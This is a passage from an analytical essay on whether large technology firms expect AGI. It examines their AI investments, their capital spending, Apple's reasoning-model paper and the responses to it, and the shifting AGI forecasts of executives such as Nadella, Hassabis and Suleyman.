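| Pledged | Up to $33 billion | $50 billion |
| Paid by 1 August 2026 | $18 billion | $50 billion |
| Size or value of stake | The first $8 billion was worth over $70 billion in spring 2026 | About 5% |
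| Use of Amazon's Trainium AI chips | Up to 5 gigawatts | About 2 gigawatts, starting in 2027 |

Amazon disclosed the pledges and payments in its second-quarter filing, as 张 reported in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*. It disclosed the chip commitments with its first-quarter results.

The first $8 billion Amazon invested in Anthropic was worth $74.2 billion at the end of March 2026, more than nine times what Amazon paid. The holding consisted of $32.0 billion in non-voting preferred stock and $42.2 billion in notes that can convert into shares, according to a passage from Amazon's accounts in Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026). Amazon told Fortune (2026) that a new funding round and the conversion of some notes had triggered the latest increase. The gain is on paper, because Amazon hasn't sold the shares. In the second quarter, Amazon bought another $10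 billion of non-voting stock, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*.

The OpenAI investment reveals more about motive because its terms changed in practice. When the deal was announced in February 2026, Amazon said it would invest $15 billion at first and $35 billion more "when certain conditions are met". The Financial Times, which 张 cites, described the conditions as a stock-market listing or a major breakthrough in AI. Neither had happened by the summer. Amazon had until the end of 2028 to complete the purchase, according to a company filing reproduced by Boardroom Alpha. It nevertheless paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion in July, according to 钛媒体's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*, which takes the figures from the quarterly report.

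OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft in April and became free to sell its products through AWS. People familiar with the deal told the Financial Times that Amazon agreed to put in the full sum only after that. So although its contract let Amazon wait for a breakthrough, it paid the remaining $35 billion once it could sell OpenAI's existing models. Lee (2026), in *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion*, calls the investment a trade of capital for computing demand and cloud growth. That explanation fits the timing much better than a bet on AGI does. It also fits Amazon's long interest in OpenAI as a customer, which had worried Microsoft's executives in 2018.

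The investments have helped AWS, although they aren't the only cause of its growth. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS sales rose 39% in the third quarter to $46.0 billion and that AWS was selling the newest models from both labs. But Amazon's capital spending was so high that the company as a whole had a cash outflow of $42.4 billion over the previous 12 months.

Amazon owns part of Anthropic but has not been a reliable ally to it. In June 2026 news organisations reported that Jassy had raised concerns about an Anthropic model with US officials. This was odd for an investor, since restricting the model could have reduced both the value of Amazon's stake and AWS's sales of Claude. He may have been worried about security, including that of Amazon's own systems, and gone to officials because an investor without votes has few formal ways to change a lab's plans. Amazon was also training a competing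 model, Ergo, but it was six months away and far from good enough to replace Claude, so commercial rivalry is a weak explanation. If the report is right, Jassy took the dangers of at least one frontier model seriously, though he could have done so with little interest in AGI as a goal.

### Apple does without

By December 2026, Apple had not set up an AGI programme or told investors that it was trying to build AGI. Its main AI project, Apple Intelligence, announced in June 2024, was a set of features for its own devices, such as rewriting text and summarising notifications. Many of them ran on a model small enough to fit on a phone. Users could choose to send harder questions to ChatGPT.

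Apple was still under pressure. In March 2025 it postponed the improved Siri assistant it had been advertising. In May Eddy Cue, who runs Apple's services business, testified in the American antitrust case against Google that people might not need an iPhone in ten years, because AI could change which devices they use. Executives don't often say this about their main product, but Cue had a reason to stress how quickly AI was changing the market. Google had paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's Safari browser, and the judge was considering whether to ban such payments.

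That August, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, told staff that the company had to succeed in AI, Bloomberg reported. He reminded them that Apple was rarely first, and that personal computers had existed before the Mac and smartphones before the iPhone. Entering late is a reasonable strategy if AI is a feature Apple can add once other companies have worked out how to make it, but it would be a very bad one if the first company to build AGI kept a lasting lead.

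Apple's spending was consistent with Cook's view. In its 2025 financial year it spent about $12.7 billion on capital projects and around $90 billion on buying back its own shares. The capital figure understates Apple's use of data centres, because the company also rents space in other companies' facilities and counts the rent as an ordinary expense. Even so, Apple could have afforded a much larger AI programme. In July 2025, when Meta offered Ruoming Pang, the head of Apple's foundation-models team, a package reportedly worth more than $200 million, Apple let him leave.

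A company can fake restraint more easily than it can fake spending $100 billion on data centres, and Apple might simply have been slow. Its leaders had wanted a much better Siri and failed to build one on time. The buybacks are still informative, because Apple was free to spend the money on chips instead.

### The paper on reasoning models

In June 2025, six Apple researchers released *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), days before the company's annual developer conference. Many people took the paper as an explanation of Apple's caution. The researchers tested reasoning models on puzzles that they could make harder in small steps without changing the rules.

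One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes

2ⁿ − 1 moves,

so 8 discs need 255 moves, 10 need 1,023 and 15 need 32,767. On easy puzzles the reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones. On moderately hard puzzles they did clearly better, and beyond some level of difficulty both kinds failed almost completely. As the reasoning models approached that level, they wrote out less reasoning before answering, although they had room to write more. They did no better on the Tower of Hanoi when the researchers gave them the method for solving it.

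The quickest reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Alex Lawsen, who listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author. Lawsen later said it was partly a joke and contained mistakes, but two of its objections were serious. Some versions of another puzzle, about getting a group across a river, had no solution, and the researchers had marked the models wrong for not solving them. The longest Tower of Hanoi solutions also exceeded the models' output limit. When Lawsen asked models to write a short program that would produce the moves for 15 discs, they succeeded.

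The objection about space can explain only some of the models' failures. If a move takes about 10 tokens to write down, 15 discs need about 330,000 tokens, far above the limit of 64,000 that Apple's researchers used. But 10 discs need only about 10,000, and the models were already failing there.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) reran both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, and the results partly supported each side. Given only solvable river crossings, the models handled more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, they still had trouble at around 8 discs, even when the researchers let them solve it a few moves at a time.

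A sudden collapse need not mean that a model has reached the limit of its reasoning. Suppose that it gets each move right 99.9% of the time and that its mistakes are independent. Its chance of a perfect solution is then

0.999^(2ⁿ − 1),

which is 77% for 8 discs, 36% for 10 and under 2% for 12. A model that is only slightly careless would look competent at 8 discs and hopeless at 12. This doesn't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder, which remains the paper's most interesting result.

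If the paper was meant as a forecast about AI, it has held up poorly. On the set of very long tasks in Amazon's December 2026 comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 5.7% of the time and the newer Fable 5.2 succeeded 72.6% of the time. These tasks differ from the paper's puzzles, but a model that loses its way after many steps will also do badly on them.

The paper is poor evidence of why Apple stayed out of the race. It reports an experiment by researchers, and no Apple executive has used it in a public document to justify a budget. Seven months later, Apple chose models from one of the companies most committed to reasoning.

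### Apple rents a model

On 12 January 2026, Apple and Google announced in a joint statement that the next generation of Apple's foundation models would be based on Google's Gemini. They said Apple had judged Google's technology "the most capable foundation" for its models. Apple would continue to run its AI features on its devices and private servers to keep its privacy promises.

Bloomberg had reported the previous November that Apple would pay Google about $1 billion a year for its AI technology. That is about 8% of Apple's 2025 capital spending and a twentieth of what Google paid Apple for search traffic in 2022. Google spends tens of billions of dollars a year to produce the technology, but Apple can rent it for much less because Google wants Apple as a customer and can spread the cost across other users.

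Apple keeps control of its product and buys the AI models, much as Nadella recommends to Microsoft's customers. It would be in trouble if Google stopped selling its best models, or if people came to care mainly about personal agents such as Meta's Muse and the phone became a commodity. Apple has some protection because an agent needs a device, and more than a billion people carry one that Apple controls. In China, where Google's models aren't available, Apple arranged to use Alibaba's AI in iPhones, as Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed in February 2025.

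### Alibaba makes AGI its first goal

A week after Tsai spoke about Apple, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that the company's primary objective was now to achieve AGI. Alibaba is best known for online shopping, but it also runs China's largest cloud business and develops Qwen, a family of language models whose weights it mostly gives away.

Wu gave an economic reason for pursuing AGI on the earnings call of 20 February 2025. He defined AGI as AI that can do 80% or more of what people can do, and said that wages for mental and physical work make up about half of the world's GDP. AI that could do most of that work might therefore create the largest industry in the world. Wu was more specific than Zuckerberg, who had declined a year earlier to give a short definition of general intelligence. But Wu's definition still isn't precise enough to test, because nobody has a list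 of the things people can do.

Four days later Alibaba pledged to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. It pointed out that this was more than it had spent on them in the previous decade. The pledge looks less dramatic beside Alibaba's most recent accounts. Spread over 12 quarters, it comes to

380 ÷ 12 ≈ 31.7 billion yuan a quarter,

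and Alibaba had spent 31.8 billion yuan on capital projects in the quarter that ended in December 2024. It was promising to continue at a rate it had already reached. It roughly kept to this, spending about 120 billion yuan over the four quarters to September 2025, and that November Wu said the original sum might turn out to be too small.

Wu went further on 24 September 2025 at Alibaba's cloud conference in Hangzhou. He said AGI was now a certainty but only a beginning, and that the final goal was artificial superintelligence. He described three stages. AI first learns from what people have written. It then helps people by using tools and carrying out tasks, which he thought was the current stage. In the last stage, it connects to the physical world, learns from raw data it collects for itself, and improves itself until it surpasses people. He also said Alibaba would spend more than the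 380 billion yuan it had pledged, but he gave no new total.

In the same speech he predicted that large models would become the operating system of the future and that the world might eventually have only five or six giant cloud platforms, of which Alibaba intended to be one. His superintelligence plan was therefore also a sales pitch for computing to an audience of cloud customers. Alibaba could rent out the same data centres if superintelligence never arrived. But he didn't need the third stage to sell cloud services, since Jassy was predicting a trillion-dollar cloud business without it.

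### DeepSeek and the American labs

DeepSeek, a much smaller AI company also based in Hangzhou, released its R1 reasoning model on 20 January 2025, a month before Wu's statement about AGI. R1 came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model on many tests, and anyone could download it. Tsai later said that Alibaba's engineering leaders cancelled their Chinese New Year holidays and slept at the office to speed up their work. On the first day of that holiday, 29 January, Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Max and claimed that it beat DeepSeek's main model.

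Alibaba's spending is harder to attribute to DeepSeek, because its capital expenditure had already risen about 80% from the previous quarter in the quarter ending December 2024, before R1 was released. Wu had made AI one of the company's two priorities in September 2023, soon after becoming chief executive and less than a year after ChatGPT came out. American labs had created the market Alibaba was building for, and American cloud companies had shown how much it might cost to supply.

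DeepSeek more plausibly affected the timing and the tone. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, openly said he was trying to build AGI, and its success made that ambition seem more credible for a Chinese company. It also gave investors a reason to believe that Chinese labs could compete despite American limits on the chips they could buy. Politics may also have made it a good time to announce an ambitious plan. On 17 February, three days before the announcement, Xi Jinping met leading entrepreneurs, including Liang and Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, whose public clash with regulators in 2020 had preceded years of trouble for the company.

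Alibaba's domestic and American competitors also push it in different directions on open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, so at home Alibaba mostly competes with companies that give their models away, and it has to do the same to keep developers interested. But it withholds the weights of its most capable models. In mid-November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights and claimed that it performed as well as models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*.

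This probably reflects Alibaba's usual business practice rather than a turn away from openness because the company now believes it is close to something powerful. Alibaba had also withheld the weights of Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025 and of Qwen3-Max that September. It sells access to its largest models through its cloud and uses the free ones to attract customers. Meta divides its models in much the same way.

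## What capital spending shows

Alibaba pledged about $53 billion over three years when it made AGI its main objective. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon together spent about four times that amount in the three months from July to September 2026. Spending on this scale doesn't prove that a company's leaders expect AGI. Amazon, which spends the most, has largely stopped using the term.

### Spending since 2019

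The table gives each firm's capital expenditure in billions of dollars and, in brackets, as a share of revenue. The figures for completed years come from the companies' annual reports and earnings releases. Microsoft's financial year ends in June and Apple's in September.

| Year | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Amazon | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 23.5 (15%) | 13.9 (11%) | 15.7 (22%) | 12.7 (5%) | 10.5 (4%) |
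| 2020 | 22.3 (12%) | 15.4 (11%) | 15.7 (18%) | 35.0 (9%) | 7.3 (3%) |
| 2021 | 24.6 (10%) | 20.6 (12%) | 19.2 (16%) | 55.4 (12%) | 11.1 (3%) |
| 2022 | 31.5 (11%) | 23.9 (12%) | 32.0 (27%) | 58.3 (11%) | 10.7 (3%) |
| 2023 | 32.3 (10%) | 28.1 (13%) | 28.1 (21%) | 48.1 (8%) | 11.0 (3%) |
| 2024 | 52.5 (15%) | 44.5 (18%) | 39.2 (24%) | 77.7 (12%) | 9.4 (2%) |
| 2025 | 91.4 (23%) | 64.6 (23%) | 72.2 (36%) | 128 (18%) | 12.7 (3%) |
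| 2026 | 195–205 planned | 116.0 (35%) | 135–145 planned | about 220 planned | no published target |

The 2026 capital spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft add up to between $720 billion and $740 billion. A decade earlier, the same companies spent a combined $31 billion, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). Alphabet began 2026 with a plan to spend $175–185 billion, according to Kaohoon International's *Alphabet Projects 2026 Capex Surge after Strong Quarterly Results*, and had raised it to $195–205 billion by July (S&P Global, 2026). Microsoft expects to spend about $170 billion in calendar 2026 on a broader measure that includes some leases, according to Herrera (2026) in *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*. The total also includes Meta's latest range, from Gerut (2026) in *Meta's revenue surges 26%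 to $64.6 billion*, and Amazon's plan, from D'Innocenzio (2026) in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*.

Capital spending has also grown much faster than revenue. From July to September 2026, it equaled 38% of revenue at Amazon, 40% at Alphabet, 49% at Microsoft and 54% at Meta.

The surge in capital spending began a year or more after the alarm over chatbots. In 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT came out, Alphabet's capital spending barely rose, Meta's and Amazon's fell, and the four firms' combined total dropped from about $146 billion to $137 billion. Their leaders may have wanted to spend more on AI that year but been held back by a shortage of Nvidia's best chips and the long time it takes to plan data centres. Amazon was also cutting back after a huge expansion of its warehouses during the pandemic.

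Comparisons between the firms are rougher than the table suggests. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft's own figure for capital expenditure includes finance leases (long leases that accountants treat much like purchases), whereas Alphabet's covers only cash purchases. The table leaves out Microsoft's finance leases. Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue* reports that Microsoft spent more than $145 billion by its own measure in its 2026 financial year, which is a quarter more than the table shows.

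An accounting change can alter a company's capital spending total without changing what it builds. In 2026 Microsoft decided to spread the cost of its data centres over a longer period, which meant many future leases would no longer count as capital expenditure. CFO Dive reports that this lowered Microsoft's stated plan for the year from $190 billion to about $175 billion.

### Existing customers or frontier models

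None of the firms publishes the share of its capital spending that goes to training frontier models, though they disclose more about what they buy. Alphabet planned to spend about 60% of its 2026 budget on servers and the rest on data centres and networking equipment. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that roughly two-thirds of its latest quarterly spending went on short-lived assets, mainly processors. By October the share was about three-quarters, according to 第一财经's *微软最新财报出炉* (2026). These breakdowns don't reveal how much goes to training, because the same server can be used to train a model one month and to answer customers' questions the next.

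Alphabet said the 2026 increase in capital spending would pay for Google DeepMind's computing and for growing demand from cloud customers, but did not say how much would go to each. When the company reported results in October 2025, Pichai had mentioned customers first, saying "We are investing to meet customer demand" (Reuters, *Alphabet hikes capex again after earnings beat on strong ad, cloud demand*, 2025).

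Demand for cloud computing is clearly strong. In the third quarter of 2026 Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion and its operating income tripled, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Azure grew 48%, and Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said that demand still exceeded supply. Amazon's cloud business had $578 billion of unfulfilled orders, 华尔街见闻 reports. A cloud company with figures like these would build data centres quickly even if it were not pursuing AGI.

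Some of the customers are frontier labs, however. Microsoft says that nearly 90% of its $214 billion in annual cloud revenue came from other customers, which leaves at least $21 billion from the labs. The $214 billion includes Office subscriptions and other software that has little to do with AI training. If the labs spent their whole share on Azure, they supplied about a fifth of Azure's $100 billion in revenue. Anthropic alone has committed to pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion for computing between November 2026 and May 2033, or nearly $7 billion a year, whether or not it uses the capacity.

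Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's working AI compute for research, training and serving its users. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Training accounts for only part of that, since all these developers also run models for the public. Final training runs can cost little compared with data centres. Microsoft's run for MAI-Base-2 probably cost about 0.1% of a year's capital spending.

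Most of the money is therefore probably for something other than training frontier models. Some of it has nothing to do with AI, such as the robots and satellites included in Amazon's $220 billion. But even a tenth of the four firms' planned spending would be more than $70 billion, so frontier research could be a minor use of the data centres and still be one of the most expensive research programmes in history.

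Meta's spending is harder to explain this way because it has no large cloud business with outside customers waiting to use its chips. Better AI does help it choose posts and advertisements, and its revenue rose 26% in the third quarter, so some of the spending supports the existing business. But Meta spends the largest share of its revenue on capital projects of the four companies.

### How the firms pay

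For years the firms paid for their data centres with cash from their businesses. Epoch AI compared that cash with capital spending at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, and noted that if spending kept growing on trend, the firms' free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending) would fall to zero or below. Of the four biggest spenders, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have now reached that point.

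Alphabet generated $42.3 billion of cash from its businesses in the third quarter of 2026 and spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment. It more than covered the difference by selling $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares, and it bought back no stock, according to Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026). Meta's free cash flow was negative $2.1 billion in the same quarter.

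Amazon's change was larger, from a cash inflow of $14.8 billion over 12 months to an outflow of $42.4 billion a year later. Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026) attributes the swing mainly to a $94.8 billion increase in purchases of property and equipment, which Amazon said was primarily for AI. Microsoft, the exception, had $19.6 billion of free cash flow in the quarter to June, and Hood expects it to stay positive through the following financial year.

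These companies are not in distress. Alphabet made a $26.2 billion profit in the quarter when it ran short of cash. But its filing lists $1.08 trillion of spending commitments, some extending past 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). That is about two years of revenue at its latest quarterly rate.

The debt is riskier because some cloud companies own stakes in their customers. If a lab can't pay its computing bill, a cloud company that invested in it loses a customer and part of its investment at the same time, but still owes its bondholders.

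The borrowing is very weak evidence about AGI. Lenders only have to believe that Alphabet will stay solvent, because they receive the same interest whether or not it builds a superintelligence.

The share sales are a bit more informative. A leader who felt sure that AGI would make the company many times more valuable would rather borrow than sell new shares at today's price, because the new shareholders would take part of the gain. Alphabet has both borrowed and sold shares. Meta is planning a new class of non-voting stock, which would raise cash while protecting Zuckerberg's control, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). Selling shares suggests that company leaders aren't certain of such a gain, although a cautious finance chief might do it just to limit debt.

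### Spending as a forecast

Sarma and colleagues treat the big firms' investment as an implicit forecast of transformative AI. They contrast it with the AI boom of the 1980s, when the most ambitious single project, Cyc, received only about $500 million over a decade to build a store of common-sense knowledge by hand. The largest technology firms now spend hundreds of times that amount every year. The comparison is a little unfair, because Cyc's money funded research, while most of today's spending goes to data centres with many uses. Microsoft's final training run for MAI-Base-2 probably cost less than Cyc.

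Capital spending is limited evidence of when AGI will arrive. The firms that invest the most are often the ones that make the boldest predictions, so their spending and their predictions aren't independent evidence. An executive might predict AGI by 2030 to justify a budget, and an analyst might then cite the budget as a reason to expect AGI by 2030, which counts one opinion twice. A firm may also spend because letting a competitor build AGI first would be catastrophic, even if it doubts that anyone will build it soon.

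Sarma and colleagues add that a few very rich companies may have nowhere better to put so much money. This explanation was stronger when the firms paid with spare cash. They now sell bonds as well, which a company that only wanted somewhere to put its profits would have no reason to do.

Spending also matters to forecasts more directly, because building AGI may take a great deal of money. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) listed ten things that would have to go right, gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied them to get 0.4%. The ten included the invention of the necessary algorithms, at 60%, and a massive expansion in the production of chips and power, at 46%. They thought that if AGI needed a huge number of chips, the investment would be nearly impossible, especially if the return was uncertain.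 They were forecasting AI that could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, a much higher standard than most companies' idea of AGI.

Alphabet was then spending about a tenth of its revenue on capital projects, and it now spends four-tenths. Spending on that scale makes the expansion in chips and power more likely. But even if that expansion were certain, the overall probability would rise only to about 0.9%, because the other nine steps would still have to succeed.

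How much the spending reveals about leaders' beliefs depends on how often firms would spend this much without expecting AGI. Suppose an observer starts with a 20% chance that a company's leaders expect AGI within ten years. The observer thinks that leaders who expect it would spend this heavily 90% of the time, and that other leaders would do so 60% of the time. After seeing the spending, the chance that these leaders expect AGI is

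(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27%.

Even spending this large is only weak evidence that a company's leaders expect AGI, because leaders who don't expect it also have good reasons to spend as much.

### Why a doubter might spend as much

Pichai gave one of those reasons on Alphabet's earnings call in July 2024, when he said that the risk of under-investing was "dramatically greater" than the risk of over-investing. He added that the infrastructure would be useful to Google even if the company built too much. Zuckerberg made a similar argument on a podcast in September 2025, saying that it would be very unfortunate if Meta misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that he thought the risk of investing too little was higher.

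A simple example shows how far this argument can go. Suppose that if a firm builds data centres and the big AI market never arrives, it wastes $100 billion. If the market does arrive and the firm hasn't built, missing out costs it $1 trillion. Let *p* be the probability that the market arrives. Building is worth it when the expected loss from staying out is larger than the expected waste:

*p* × $1,000 billion > (1 − *p*) × $100 billion,

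which is true when *p* is above 100 ÷ 1,100, or about 9%. A chief executive who thought there was a 90% chance of wasting the money should still build.

The answer is quite sensitive to the numbers, as the table shows. Each row makes only one change to the example.

| Change | Building pays above |
|---|---|
| No change | 9% |
| The firm recovers half the cost of overbuilding by finding other uses | 5% |
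| Overbuilding wastes $200 billion | 17% |
| Missing out costs $300 billion | 25% |
| Building prevents the loss only one time in four, and otherwise wastes the money | 36% |

The second row illustrates Pichai's point about useful infrastructure. The last may be closest to the firms' real position, because several of them are building at once and can't all win the same market. The $200 billion row is more realistic for Alphabet than the original example, because Alphabet plans to spend about that much in 2026 alone.

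The example also treats a one-in-ten chance of losing $1 trillion as equivalent to a certain loss of $100 billion. A company that could not survive a failed investment should demand better odds, and Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, seems to have been thinking about this when she warned Wang about failure. Borrowing makes the problem worse. But a firm can build in stages and stop if demand disappoints, which makes it cheaper to start.

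*p* is the probability of anything that would make staying out cost $1 trillion, which includes some fairly ordinary events as well as AGI. Google's search business brings in about $63 billion a quarter. If chatbots took half of that for eight years, Google would lose about $1 trillion in revenue, even if nobody had built AGI. A leader who gave AGI a 2% chance and the collapse of search a 30% chance could approve the same budget as a leader who expected superintelligence by 2030.

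### What would show firmer belief

The strongest evidence that a firm expects AGI would be spending that made sense only if AGI arrived. A firm that expected it soon might turn away paying cloud customers and give most of its chips to its own researchers. Microsoft did a little of this when it accepted slower Azure growth to supply its own research and products. Google has done nearly the opposite by renting chips to Anthropic while its own coding researchers were short of them.

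Demand has stayed ahead of supply, so there has been no chance to see whether a firm would keep building at the same pace after its customers stopped asking for more. That chance may come soon. Gerut cites a forecast of $1.2 trillion in capital spending on technology infrastructure for 2027, up from $790 billion in 2026. S&P Global (2026) reports that analysts expect five companies, the four discussed here and Oracle, to account for 52% of all capital spending by the S&P 500's members by 2028, up from 30% in 2025. If cloud growth slowed and the firms kept to plans like these, customer demand would no longer be a good explanation for their spending.

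How firms use the rest of their money is also informative. Microsoft returned more than $43 billion to shareholders in its 2026 financial year, equal to more than a third of its cash spending on property and equipment. A company that thought it was in the last few years of a race to superintelligence would probably have tried to buy more chips instead, even if it might not have been able to get many more. Alphabet, by contrast, has stopped buying back its shares.

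Of the large technology firms, Meta spends most like a company that firmly believes in superintelligence. It spends more than half its revenue on capital projects without a big cloud business to justify them, and it is moving money out of virtual reality, until recently Zuckerberg's favourite project. Even so, by July 2026 it was planning to sell spare computing power to other companies. Zuckerberg would probably have used that power at Meta if he were confident that superintelligence was close.

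## What leaders and staff believe

Leaders who expect AGI and leaders who doubt it might approve the same budget, so their statements are still needed as evidence of what they expect. An executive loses nothing by predicting AGI, but anyone can compare a dated prediction with the same person's earlier ones, and eventually with events.

### Nadella's growth test

In February 2025 Satya Nadella told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it was "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for companies to claim AGI milestones for themselves. He proposed testing for economic growth instead, and suggested a threshold of 10% a year for the world economy. At that rate the economy would double in about seven years, compared with about 23 at 3%. Olson wrote in *Tech giants need to stop racing to build AI gods* that Nadella had derided "the AGI effort", but he was objecting more narrowly to companies judging their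 own progress.

He also had a contractual reason to object, because OpenAI's board could still trigger the AGI clause by declaring AGI. A test based on world economic growth would have delayed that declaration for years, perhaps permanently.

Economic growth is hard to fake, but it's a slow signal. Companies need years to reorganise around a new technology, so AI could become capable of most intellectual work long before the effect appeared in GDP figures.

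That November, Patel asked Nadella why being able to swap one model for another would help Microsoft if AI could learn on the job. He described a scenario in which copies of one company's model do every kind of job in the economy and pool what they learn. That model would then pull ahead of its competitors in something that "almost looks like a sort of intelligence explosion".

Nadella agreed that it would be "game set match" if only one model was in wide use, had access to all the data and learned continually. But he didn't expect that to happen. Several models were already competing in coding, and he thought continual learning would give a model an advantage in some industries and countries but not in all of them at once. He compared models to databases, where no single product has ever taken the whole market.

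Some listeners concluded that Nadella doesn't believe in AGI, or at least doesn't expect it soon. Others thought he had only rejected the idea of a single winner, which is closer to what he said. People are general intelligences too, and employers still hire many different ones. (Patel's point was that people can't merge what they have learned, and Nadella didn't really answer it.)

The February interview contains better evidence of doubt. When Patel asked about AI taking over cognitive labour, Nadella replied that such labour isn't static. Once an agent sorts his email, he said, he can spend his time on higher-level work, such as reviewing the three drafts the agent selects for him. But an AGI in the usual sense could review the drafts too. Nadella seems to have been imagining excellent software that always leaves the next level of work to people.

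By 2026 Microsoft's CEO was calling himself "AGI-pilled", though only "at an economy level", which is close to the growth test he had proposed a year earlier. His vocabulary seems to have changed more than his opinion. That September he said the AI industry was "way too self-obsessed" and that ordinary people wanted to see some benefit from it, according to Endicott (2026) in *Microsoft's CEO admits the AI industry is self-obsessed*. Endicott thought Microsoft's own AI executives weren't listening.

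### Hassabis's forecasts

Demis Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* describes a test Hassabis has proposed. Researchers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity by itself, as Einstein had by 1915.

Fortune (2023) reported that in May 2023 he expected "very capable, very general systems in the next few years". That forecast is too vague to tie to a particular year, but his later ones are more specific.

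| When he spoke | Forecast for AGI | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Three to five years | 2028–2030 |
| March 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| May 2025 | Just after 2030 | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By 2031 |
| June 2026 | Three to five years, give or take one | About 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

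He gave the first of these forecasts to Big Technology and the last to The Wall Street Journal, whose magazine had named him its technology innovator of the year. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said. The Paper, a Chinese news site that also traced his April and June figures, called it his most urgent forecast so far.

If a forecaster learns nothing new, the time left in the forecast should shrink by a year every year. The window Hassabis gave in early 2025 should therefore have shrunk to between one and slightly more than three years by October 2026, and "two to three years" fits within that range. But in spring 2025 he was talking about the 2030s, and since then he has moved the date earlier by at least a few months and perhaps several years. Kanchwala adds that other outlets quote still longer windows from early 2026. Hassabis seems to have become more cautious for a while and then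 changed his mind back, rather than steadily cutting his forecast from ten years to two.

Hassabis has kept a high standard for AGI throughout. In the early 2025 interview he said that AI could play Go at the level of a world champion, but he asked whether it could have invented Go. He thought anyone who declared AGI that year would probably be doing it for marketing. Greg Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" came a year later. Hassabis evidently disagreed, since he still thought in October 2026 that AGI was two years away.

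Hassabis also disagrees with some colleagues about how to reach AGI. He told CMSWire that he doesn't share Yann LeCun's view that large language models are a dead end, and that the only debate for him is whether they are a key component of AGI or the only one. In June 2026, at an advertising festival in Cannes, he doubted that a model could reach AGI by improving itself on code and text alone, arguing that intelligence has to understand the physical world, according to AI科技大本营's *现代AI九成突破都来自我们！”面对核心团队被挖，谷歌DeepMind掌门人的回应挺硬* (2026). Sergey Brin, who also expects AGI fairly soon, treats coding as the main route in his memos.

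He runs Isomorphic Labs, an AI drug company whose investors will like to hear that AI is about to transform science. The company raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 and hoped to apply for its first human trial by the end of the year. The Paper cites its progress as one of the grounds for his shorter forecast. On the other hand, he told the Journal that he wants to use AGI first to work on fundamental physics, a goal with little commercial appeal.

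### Suleyman grows more nervous

Mustafa Suleyman's views changed faster than Nadella's or Hassabis's, and not always in one direction. In November 2025, when he launched Microsoft's superintelligence team, Suleyman wrote that reasoning models had already taken the field past "an inflection point on the journey towards superintelligence". According to The National (2025), he said on BBC radio a month later that anyone who wasn't "a little bit afraid" wasn't paying attention.

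At about that time, it seems, he also said that he saw no self-improving systems yet. According to Dataconomy, he thought AI that could set its own goals, improve its own code and act autonomously might emerge in five to ten years. But Storyboard18's *Microsoft AI Chief warns Superintelligence may become too powerful* reports that he agreed with Hassabis that AGI could arrive within five years, with AI matching people at most tasks. These forecasts are hard to reconcile, because a system that matches people at most tasks ought to be able to improve some code.

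His predictions about jobs, by contrast, became more modest. Early in 2026 he said that AI would automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks* (Okemwa, 2026) reports that by June he was saying AI would take over mundane tasks but wouldn't replace white-collar workers on that schedule, and calls this a reversal. He may have thought he was only distinguishing tasks from jobs. He had good reason to make that distinction, because Microsoft sells Copilot to companies with many office workers.

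In September, on Nilay Patel's podcast for The Verge, Suleyman discussed whether the industry should slow down (Patel, *Microsoft AI CEO says AI threats are real*). In November he said that AI improving AI was a dangerous capability and made him "really, really nervous". Abhijith (2026), in *Really, really nervous*, pointed out that Microsoft was nevertheless hurrying towards the frontier of AI and putting agents into Windows. By 7 December Suleyman expected models to exceed human performance no later than 2028, though he insisted that they weren't conscious (Lichtenberg, 2026, *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*).

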